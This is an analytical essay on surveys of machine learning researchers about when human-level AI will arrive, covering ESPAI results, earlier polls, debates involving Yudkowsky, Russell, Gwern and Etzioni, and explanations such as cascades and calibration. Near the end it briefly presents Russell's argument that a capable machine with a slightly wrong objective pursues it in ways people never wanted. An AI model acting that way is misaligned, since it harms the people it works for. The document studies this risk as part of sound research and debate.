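# How machine learning researchers' forecasts of human-level AI moved earlier, and what that says about the earlier consensus

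## The claim and the measurements it rests on

Human-level AI is, roughly, a machine that can do everything people can do intellectually. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked people who publish at the leading machine learning conferences when they expect it to arrive, in a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Each round gives a median year, by which the respondents' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median was 2061 in the 2016 survey, then moved one year earlier, to 2060, in the 2022 survey and another thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey.

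Some people who worry about the risks of AI think that experts with good reasons for forecasting human-level AI in 2060 would not have moved the date thirteen years earlier within a year. They think forecasts had stayed late because of a shared sense of which opinions a serious researcher could voice, and that the field's dismissal of human-level AI deserved less deference than it got.

### What the medians measure

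The ESPAI team asks about two endpoints. The main one is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They judge feasibility, not adoption, and assume that science continues without major disruption. The other endpoint, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The medians above are all for HLMI. For FAOL, the median year was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

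An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the automation of all tasks and of all occupations ought to arrive close together, yet in 2023 the forecasts were about seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they think it may be a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answer. The gap matters because someone could quote the 2022 forecast for occupations, 2164, to show that the field dismissed human-level AI, even though the same respondents, taken together, gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029, only seven years away. That 10% is an average over people who disagreed widely, so a typical respondent may not have held it, but it does not suggest a confident dismissal.

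### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine learning researchers confidently dismissed the prospect of human-level AI any time soon.
2. Their forecasts later moved sharply earlier.
3. They had underestimated scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more parameters, data and computation with little change in method.
4. Calibrated people, whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, would not have erred in this way.
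5. Therefore group norms, and not evidence, held the old view in place.

The surveys bear directly on the move in the forecasts and much less on the rest of the claim. Even the earlier dismissal is hard to establish, because what researchers said in public may differ from what they answered in a questionnaire. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, recalls in *FAQ*, a defence of their method, that people often assumed or stated that nobody working in AI worried about it as a threat to humanity's existence. Yet in every round since 2016, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. This suggests that the field was less dismissive than its reputation, and a gap between reputation and private opinion is where one would look for the influence of a norm.

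### Who has argued what

Four writers have made large parts of this case, but none has made all of it. Their essays came out before the 2023 survey's results, so none could have cited the thirteen-year move.

The earliest is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* lists it as a new post. Yudkowsky held that most talk of human-level AI being far away, like most talk of it being near, came from "no models" of progress at all. His main evidence is a conference panel whose well-known members mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. They suggested a robot that unloads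 a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panellists had begun to consult a model of the field only when he asked for specifics, and that their earlier statements had been what he calls socially desirable verbal behavior.

Yudkowsky also used the 2016 survey, in which the 50% point was 44 years away for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 121 for full automation of labor (FAOL). He thought this gap arose because people had to estimate something they could not estimate and sensed which answer was the proper one. A commenter replied that the FAOL group had first estimated dates for automating a series of occupations, and may simply have made each answer later than the last. Grace and colleagues list that sequence of questions as a possible explanation,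 so the gap is weak evidence of a norm, though still decent evidence that people had not thought hard. Yudkowsky asserted the dismissal and the norms, but he did not mention the later revision, and his case does not rest on scaling.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote more about the risks of AI than about when human-level AI would arrive. His 2019 magazine article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, drawn from his book *Human Compatible*, described "various forms of denial" among researchers. One example was Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about superhuman AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another was a report by the AI100 organization that said superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell found no argument for this in the report and suspected "tribalism", an instinct to close ranks against perceived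 attacks on AI. He did not discuss scaling or say that researchers' forecasts were badly calibrated.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, came closest to making the whole argument. He was responding to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor and a similar design. It could learn new tasks from a few examples, though nobody had built it to do so. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that AI researchers had no coherent model of why this had worked, did not learn from failed predictions, and cared mainly about "supporting the status quo, placating public concern, and remaining respectable". Its sharpest criticism was that they would have made the same public statements about AI risk whether or not scaling worked. If that is true, the statements carried no information about whether it would. But Gwern's evidence is the tone of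 public remarks from 2014 to 2016, not a record of the probabilities researchers gave. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* described researchers who had scoffed at GPT-3 on its release and within half a year were saying they had predicted it all along.

In August 2023, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* how rational colleagues with shared values could disagree so strongly about the gravest risks, and he called for more humility. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said ChatGPT had made him realize that things were moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. This supports the claim that researchers underestimated progress, at least for Bengio and, by his account, his colleagues. He was not claiming that norms produced the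 field's forecasts.

None of them argues the step about calibration in detail, though the conclusion depends heavily on it. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. Of the things to which a calibrated person gives 10%, about one in ten happens, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay illustrated this with a twenty-sided die that someone rolls until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the roll that succeeds. A forecaster who gives that estimate just before the successful roll is off by 19 rolls but has made no mistake. About one time in seven, the 1 comes up within the first three rolls.

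Similarly, the 2022 respondents jointly gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, so its arrival that year would not have proved their forecast wrong. The 2023 median doesn't prove the 2022 median wrong either, since it shows only what researchers believed a year later. And as Yudkowsky saw, a person can say "fifty years" and turn out to be right without having had any reason for saying it. Whether a forecast was reasonable depends on what the forecaster knew and how they used it. Nobody knew the odds for human-level AI the way everyone knows them for a die, so the fair complaint against the researchers would be that they claimed more certainty than their knowledge allowed, not that they named too late a year.

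### How a group can hold a view in place

A group norm is a shared sense in a field of which opinions are respectable to hold or voice. Herding means moving one's stated view toward what others say by more than their evidence warrants. Norms are one cause of herding, but people also herd for other reasons, such as not wanting to work the question out for themselves.

An information cascade can produce the same uniformity without social pressure. In a cascade, people follow those before them and stop adding their own evidence. Suppose two restaurants stand side by side, and each passer-by has read one private review, which picks the better place two times in three. The first customer follows her review and goes left, and the second goes left too. The third has a review that favours the right-hand restaurant, but she sees two people in the left one. Even if she allows that the second customer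 may have had a review favouring the right and tossed a coin, their choices make the odds 5 to 2 that the left is better. Her own review halves those odds to 5 to 4, so she goes left as well. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so all their choices rest on two reviews at most. If the right-hand restaurant is better, there is still a two in nine chance that the first two customers both go left and everyone else follows them.

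The people in that queue are not vain or timid. A cascade is also fragile, because one more public review favouring the restaurant on the right would make private reviews count again. A field caught in a cascade could therefore shift quickly on modest public news. A field of independent thinkers would also shift quickly if the news were big enough, so a quick shift alone doesn't show which kind of field it was.

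Yudkowsky proposed a different mechanism, pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. He took it from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. A student alone reacted 75% of the time. A student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reacted 10% of the time, and of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing. Each student looked calm while checking whether the others were alarmed, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. On this account, researchers with private doubts would have mistaken one another's calm for knowledge. Yudkowsky expected them to start saying "15 years" only once the signs were blatant enough to make it socially acceptable.

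This explanation fits panels and interviews better than it fits ESPAI, whose respondents answer individually and appear only in aggregate, so they risk little embarrassment. A norm could explain the medians only if it had shaped what researchers believed, not just what they were willing to say in front of colleagues.

### Other reasons for an earlier median

The simplest rival explanation is that researchers were responding to news. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the year or so before the 2023 survey, and perhaps anyone would have changed their forecast on seeing them. If so, forecasts by people with no stake in the field's opinion should have moved earlier at around the same time, and broadly they did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on trends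 in computing power had all shifted earlier over about five years. The report treats these methods as independent, which is generous, since traders and modellers read the same headlines and each other's work. The markets and models also had central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey it cites still had 2047. Part of that gap must come from definitions, as "every task" is a high bar, but it is also what one would expect if researchers were slow to change their forecasts.

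The shift could also come from noise or a change in the survey itself, in which case it should shrink or vanish once the questions and the population stay the same. Grace reports that the questions were almost entirely identical in every round. The population did change, from authors at two publication venues to authors at six, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion. They also ask about dates in two formats, one of which reliably draws later answers. Even in that format, respondents put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

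The mix of respondents could also matter, since people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. But changing the proportions of two groups 11 years apart cannot produce a 13-year shift, so the move from 2022 to 2023 looks real. The one-year move before it is too small to support much interpretation, because the team first reported the 2022 median as 2059, and small changes to code and data cleaning turned it into 2060.

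Finally, forecasting AI may be hard for everybody. If so, outsiders, including people who had worried about AI all along, should have missed by similar margins. Yudkowsky, while arguing for something else, gives some of the best evidence for this, with two examples of people who misjudged their own projects without following a norm against them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later.

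Gwern also admits to being surprised by GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Gwern had expected it to be hard to justify going much beyond 100 billion, and knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would do. In a 2022 essay, Gwern forecast that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction.

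Gwern, however, names a few people who did see it coming, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that affordable computers powerful enough to rival a human would arrive in the 2020s. Such people are easy to find afterwards, and nobody has counted the confident early forecasts that failed. Correcting for this would take a long list of forecasts from researchers and outsiders, scored against what happened, but Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that the field still had too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration.

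## Before 2016: earlier polls and public dismissal of human-level AI

The idea that the field confidently dismissed human-level AI is based mostly on public statements by well-known researchers. Researchers were usually less dismissive when they answered polls. In one 2013 poll, for example, the most-cited AI researchers who replied gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050.

"Dismissal" can mean the claim that human-level AI is far off, that it isn't worth discussing yet, or that it poses no danger. A person can hold any of these views without the others. For example, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom thought researchers' poll answers gave too little weight to late arrival dates, even though his 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of the dangers.

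### Failed promises and lost funding

AI's founders had been overconfident in the other direction. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion in science. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

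Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and concluded that the early hype about AI was real but that people commonly exaggerate it. Simon's best-known line, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep because machines were relatively worse at them. The most extreme forecast, a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, was attributed to Minsky in a 1970 *Life* magazine article. The reporter got Alan Turing's first name wrong, and Minsky denied making the forecast.

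The disappointment cost the field money. In 1966 an advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 James Lighthill's report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and around then DARPA, the US military's research agency, also cut its AI funding. Historians disagree about how severe the downturn was, since funding soon came in for expert systems, programs that did one narrow job such as configuring computer orders. But Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In 1976 the AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote that the field had "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

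Researchers therefore had two reasons to keep quiet about human-level AI. They had evidence that it was harder than the founders thought, and they had learned that talking about it made the field look foolish, which can create a norm against discussing it. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the 1970s, argues that the second, less creditable reason was at work in at least one case. In June 1972, ten researchers and industry figures met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence, and they held that it was too early to speculate about the effects on society. According to the study, this was disingenuous, and threats to their funding were part of the motive.

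### What researchers told pollsters

One of the ten was Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1973 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated how long it would be before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" existed. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest substantial, and a few overwhelming.

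Respondents did not say how sure they were, and AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, found little about the method and could not tell whether Michie ran the poll. Still, most respondents expected human-level AI within fifty years, and about half of those who answered the question on AI takeover thought the risk was more than negligible. The next expert poll on the subject that Muehlhauser knew of was in 2005. The gap of more than thirty years may mean that the topic had become disreputable, or only that nobody thought of running a poll.

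The firmest dismissal in any of the early polls came from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College held fifty years after the field's founding workshop there. Attendees voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 50 of the 123 votes were for more than fifty years and another 50 were for never. The wording probably explains some of these votes, because "every other aspect" invites people to think of feelings and consciousness. The same day, attendees also voted on when scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough for machines to simulate human thought, and only 14% said never.

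*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports much earlier dates from a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median dates for a machine that could pass a Turing test by conversing well enough to pass for a person: a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Goertzel and colleagues concluded that it was no longer a fringe belief that human-level AI was "just around the corner". But people go to such a conference because they are trying to build AGI, so these 21 answers cannot show what the wider field believed.

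The best of the early polls is Müller and Bostrom's, from 2012 and 2013. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They avoided "human-level intelligence" because they said it "generates resistance", and terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because people associated them with particular groups. AI Impacts later used the same name for a much higher standard, covering every task, which is one reason its 2016 survey produced a later median.

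Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. These are the median answers:

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
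| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

AGI enthusiasts supplied 42% of the replies, which made the often-quoted overall median of 2040 earlier. The most-cited researchers are a better guide to the views of the field's senior members. Their median was 2050, with a 10% chance by 2024. On average they gave a 60% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be good, 13% that it would be bad on balance, and 8% that it would be extremely bad, which the questionnaire described as "existential catastrophe".

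The main weakness is that 71 of the 100 researchers invited did not reply. The invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, and researchers who found the subject silly had little reason to respond. The medians also leave out anyone who answered "never", though only 4% of respondents did so for the 50% date. The poll may therefore have missed the most dismissive people. It does show that a good number of eminent researchers would give a date within their students' lifetimes when asked privately.

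### What researchers said in public

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The group that discussed these matters suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems. The chairs gave no probabilities or dates. Although the panel was skeptical overall, some panelists wanted more research on what an intelligence explosion would be and how likely it was.

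Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, later recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. By his account, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds five years later, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. The field had not predicted this, and many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This is an early case of researchers underestimating the importance of scale. If the panel discounted the warnings because they came from outside the field, that was a poor reason, but it was reasonable for researchers to change their minds when the machines improved.

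In February 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the problem of AI turning evil to overpopulation on Mars. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference a year later.

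Ng thought human-level AI needed very different algorithms because translation programs had processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people did. That is a fair point about how efficiently the programs learned, but even more data and computation might have made up for the inefficiency. He also went from "far off" to "not worth working on", which follows only if no early work would help.

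The strongest claim about feasibility came in the report that Russell criticized, which Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published in September 2016. In the memo that framed the project, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) had listed loss of control among the topics to study and asked whether it was possible and how it might arise. The study panel answered in AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The panel was writing about a typical North American city in 2030, and it could defensibly say that no such robots were on the horizon for that period. But a study of the next fifteen years gave it no basis for saying that they were probably impossible at any time.

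In 2015, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* listed researchers who were sceptical of the risks, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of eminent researchers who took them seriously. These lists show that both opinions existed, but not how common either was. One sceptic, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". He meant that a very intelligent machine need not act on its own account, an objection that would hold even if human-level AI were close.

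### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni then tried to settle the matter with an anonymous survey, which the AAAI sent in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The survey used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied when asked when we would achieve it. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

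Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, as evidence that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 92% of the Fellows' answers fell in that category. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes one Fellow who commented "Centuries most likely. But not never" and another who called Bostrom a "professional scare monger".

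Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked about danger, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited researchers who answered that earlier poll gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Etzioni's headline could as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was astonished that this counted as a lack of concern. By the same logic, he and Dafoe wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

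Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point. Their "more than half" was a majority of only 29 people, but Etzioni had no figure on danger to compare with it. His results also do not contradict the earlier poll on timing. The most-cited researchers had put HLMI at 2050 and gave an even chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, so a typical researcher in that group would also have chosen "more than 25 years". And because Fellows could choose only one answer, Etzioni could not distinguish someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years from someone who saw no chance.

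Etzioni apologized for quoting a Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his article had offered unique data. An eminent researcher's willingness to make that comparison, and Etzioni's willingness to print it, are better evidence of a norm of public dismissal than any of the poll's percentages. Only the 25% of Fellows who answered "never" were truly dismissive, but the AI100 panel, which included Etzioni, was closer to their view than to that of the other Fellows.

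### The case for the dismissers

The dismissers' best argument is that people had been forecasting human-level AI for sixty years and kept being wrong in the same way. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Of these, 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. If people say "about twenty years" whatever the decade and whatever they know, the same forecast in 2012 is weak evidence. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that experts should be bad at this because nobody has ever built such a machine, so forecasters get no feedback. Even the fairly cautious respondents of 1972 did poorly. The 27% who said 20 years or less were wrong by 1992, and the next 32% were wrong by 2022 unless one counts that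 year's language models as intelligent at an adult human level.

This is a good reason to distrust a confident early date, but the record is smaller than its reputation suggests. It contains only fifteen failures, most of them from before the slump in AI of the 1980s and 1990s. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a similar collection came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists, and one interviewer's subjects in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* adds that the 1972 poll has 63 usable answers, while only eleven other predictions are on record from before 1980. The typical researcher of the time may never have been as optimistic as the famous founders.

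More importantly, a bad record supports uncertainty rather than a late date. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should dramatically widen the uncertainty in any forecast of human-level AI, which counts against "hundreds of years" as much as against "twenty". John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, came closer to the right attitude in 1977, when he said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years".

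## The 2016 survey: long forecasts with wide disagreement

When Etzioni and his critics were arguing about the AAAI Fellows' forecasts in September 2016, a team that included Dafoe had already collected a larger and more detailed set. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported a combined forecast with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. Individual answers were often decades apart.

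### Who answered

The team invited 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) took part in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, and the questionnaire took about 12 minutes. The team paid people who completed it and kept their answers confidential. Researchers who thought superintelligence was a silly topic therefore had less reason to decline this survey than Müller and Bostrom's poll.

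Grace and colleagues looked up the public profiles of 399 people who had not replied to see how they differed from respondents. The non-respondents averaged about 4,500 citations, compared with 2,700 for respondents, and 11 years in the field, compared with 9. The team calls these differences small, but they mean the sample leaned towards junior researchers. This probably had little effect on the forecast dates, since neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

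Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. Grace et al. (2024) report that 259 people answered about HLMI and 97 about the full automation of labor (FAOL). Respondents to the milestone questions each got four of the 32 tasks, so between 24 and 52 people considered each task. Because the questions were assigned at random, the groups should have held similar views on average, and a very large difference between their answers probably comes from the questions.

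### From three answers to a headline year

The team asked about timing in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. (The team meant to ask about 50 years, not 40, but kept the mistake in later rounds so that the results would stay comparable.) In both formats, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

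Suppose a respondent in the fixed-probabilities format answers 10 years for a 10% chance, 30 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. The team needs a probability for every year, so it fits a gamma curve, which starts at zero in 2016 and climbs towards 100%. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time, so it can usually match two of her answers but not all three. The team therefore uses the curve with the smallest total squared error. That curve gives just under 14% after 10 years, 47% after 30 and 94% after 100. It reaches 50% after about 32 years, slightly later than she said.

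These distortions are usually small. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, found that some curves in the 2023 data matched two of the three points but missed the third, though using a more flexible curve barely changed the combined result.

The last step is to average the curves. If we add an enthusiast, whose curve is at 60% after 10 years and 95% after 30, and a sceptic, whose curve is at 0% and 3%, the average of the three is 25% after 10 years and 48% after 30. The headline year is when the average passes 50%, a few years later.

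The early part of such an average depends heavily on the people with the earliest forecasts. In this example, the combined chance after 10 years is 25%, although two of the three people put it below 15%. At the extreme, a combined 10% could come from one person in ten who is certain and nine who see no chance.

### Tasks, jobs and the wording of the question

The table compares the combined forecasts with plain medians of respondents' answers, which come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

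| | Combined forecast reaches 10% | Combined forecast reaches 50% | Median answer for the 50% date | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 9 years | 45 years | 40 years | 10% |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 20 years | 122 years | 90 years | 0.01% |

Respondents put FAOL 77 years later than HLMI, though the two should arrive close together. Among those who gave probabilities for set years, the typical chance within 20 years was a thousand times smaller for occupations (FAOL) than for tasks (HLMI). Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves, but it does show that the field's forecast for human-level AI could move by most of a century depending on which of two similar questions researchers were asked.

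The HLMI and FAOL questions differed in more than one word. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. As one of Yudkowsky's commenters pointed out, the FAOL question also came at the end of a series, which AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces. People first gave dates for four named jobs, then for an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and only then for all occupations. Their median 50% dates were 10 years for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 50 for AI researchers, 100 for the late occupation and 90 for all occupations. The last two are inconsistent, because all occupations cannot be automated before one of the last ones is. Medians don't show how many individuals made this mistake, but the group's forecasts were inconsistent even though people made all six in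 a row.

Respondents expected their own job to be automated last of the four named in the survey. Scott Alexander suggested on Slate Star Codex that they knew in detail how hard AI research was but imagined other people's work only vaguely. If so, they would give early answers to the direct HLMI question because it names no particular task and they don't picture the hard parts. The data fit this explanation, but respondents overrating the difficulty of their own work out of vanity would produce the same pattern.

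Forecasts also depended on the question format. People who gave dates typically put a 50% chance on HLMI within 40 years, while people who gave probabilities typically put only a 30% chance on it. Asking for probabilities by fixed years also produced later forecasts for the jobs and most of the tasks. Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which format was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

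Typical respondents were also more cautious about the near future than the combined curve suggests. In the fixed-years format, the median chance of HLMI within ten years was 1%. In the other format, the median date for a 10% chance was 15 years away, while the combined curve reaches 10% in nine. Alexander took the combined figure to mean that half of the experts saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, but neither median supports that. Much of the combined 10% came from a minority who gave very early dates.

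### Asia and North America

The combined forecast of respondents with a first degree from Asia put a 50% chance of human-level AI 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. The groups had 68 and 64 members respectively, according to the journal version of the paper (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018). The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Region still had a strong effect in a regression that controlled for seniority, citations, gender and question format.

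North American and Asian researchers' forecasts for automating truck driving were less than half a year apart, at about 10 years each, but their forecasts for the full automation of labor (FAOL) were 64 years apart. Self-driving vehicles already existed in 2016, so researchers could judge how well they worked, but they had little comparable evidence about the automation of every job. Retail sales fit this pattern less well, since North Americans put their automation twice as far away as Asians did.

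All of these people published at the same two conferences, and many of those from Asia were studying or working elsewhere by then. They had access to much the same technical evidence, so most of a 44-year gap must come from something else, perhaps what their teachers and newspapers had told them or which opinions people around them respected. Norms may therefore have shaped their forecasts, but a single field-wide norm would not produce this gap.

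Median forecasts were similar across groups of experts, even though individual forecasts varied widely. Grace and colleagues compare their results with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked other groups an almost identical question. Walsh's median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 for the machine learning researchers on the most comparable measure. These medians are within eight years of one another, but within one of the groups, forecasts from different regions were more than forty years apart. Similar medians are therefore poor evidence that the people surveyed agreed.

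### The milestones

Respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could reach the milestone in under a year if it chose to. The table lists five milestones, with the combined forecast from both formats and the median chance that people in the fixed-years format gave for the first ten years.

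| Milestone | People asked | Combined 50% date, in years from 2016 | Median chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 30 | 5.6 | 55% |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass plagiarism checks | 42 | 9.6 | 25% |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 | 10% |
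| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 45 | 33.8 | 5% |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 31 | 43.4 | 5% |

The question format mattered a lot, even for a concrete task like writing the essay. The combined forecast gave even odds that AI could do it within ten years, but respondents asked directly for the probability within ten years typically said one in four.

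The forecast for mathematical research was 43 years, almost the same as the 45 years for HLMI. Respondents evidently thought mathematics would be one of the last things machines mastered, long after folding laundry. Comparing the milestones with the job forecasts is unsafe because respondents gave much later dates for jobs. AI Impacts warns that such a comparison could lead someone to conclude that AI research is harder than mathematical research, when the difference is between automating a task and automating an occupation.

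Grace and colleagues pointed out that forecasts for the next decade would eventually provide evidence about how reliable the experts were. Forecasts of HLMI in thirty or seventy years could not be checked for a long time.

### Private openness or no settled view

In 2016, the AI100 panel said superhuman robots were probably not even possible. That same year, several survey respondents were almost certain that HLMI would exist by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Alexander had often heard people say that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050, but some respondents did. Russell argues that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will pursue it in ways people never wanted, and about 70% of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem.

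However, most respondents were closer to Andrew Ng on whether to do anything yet. About 63% thought working on Russell's problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Many researchers, then, accepted that human-level AI might come and might be dangerous, but thought work on the problem could wait.

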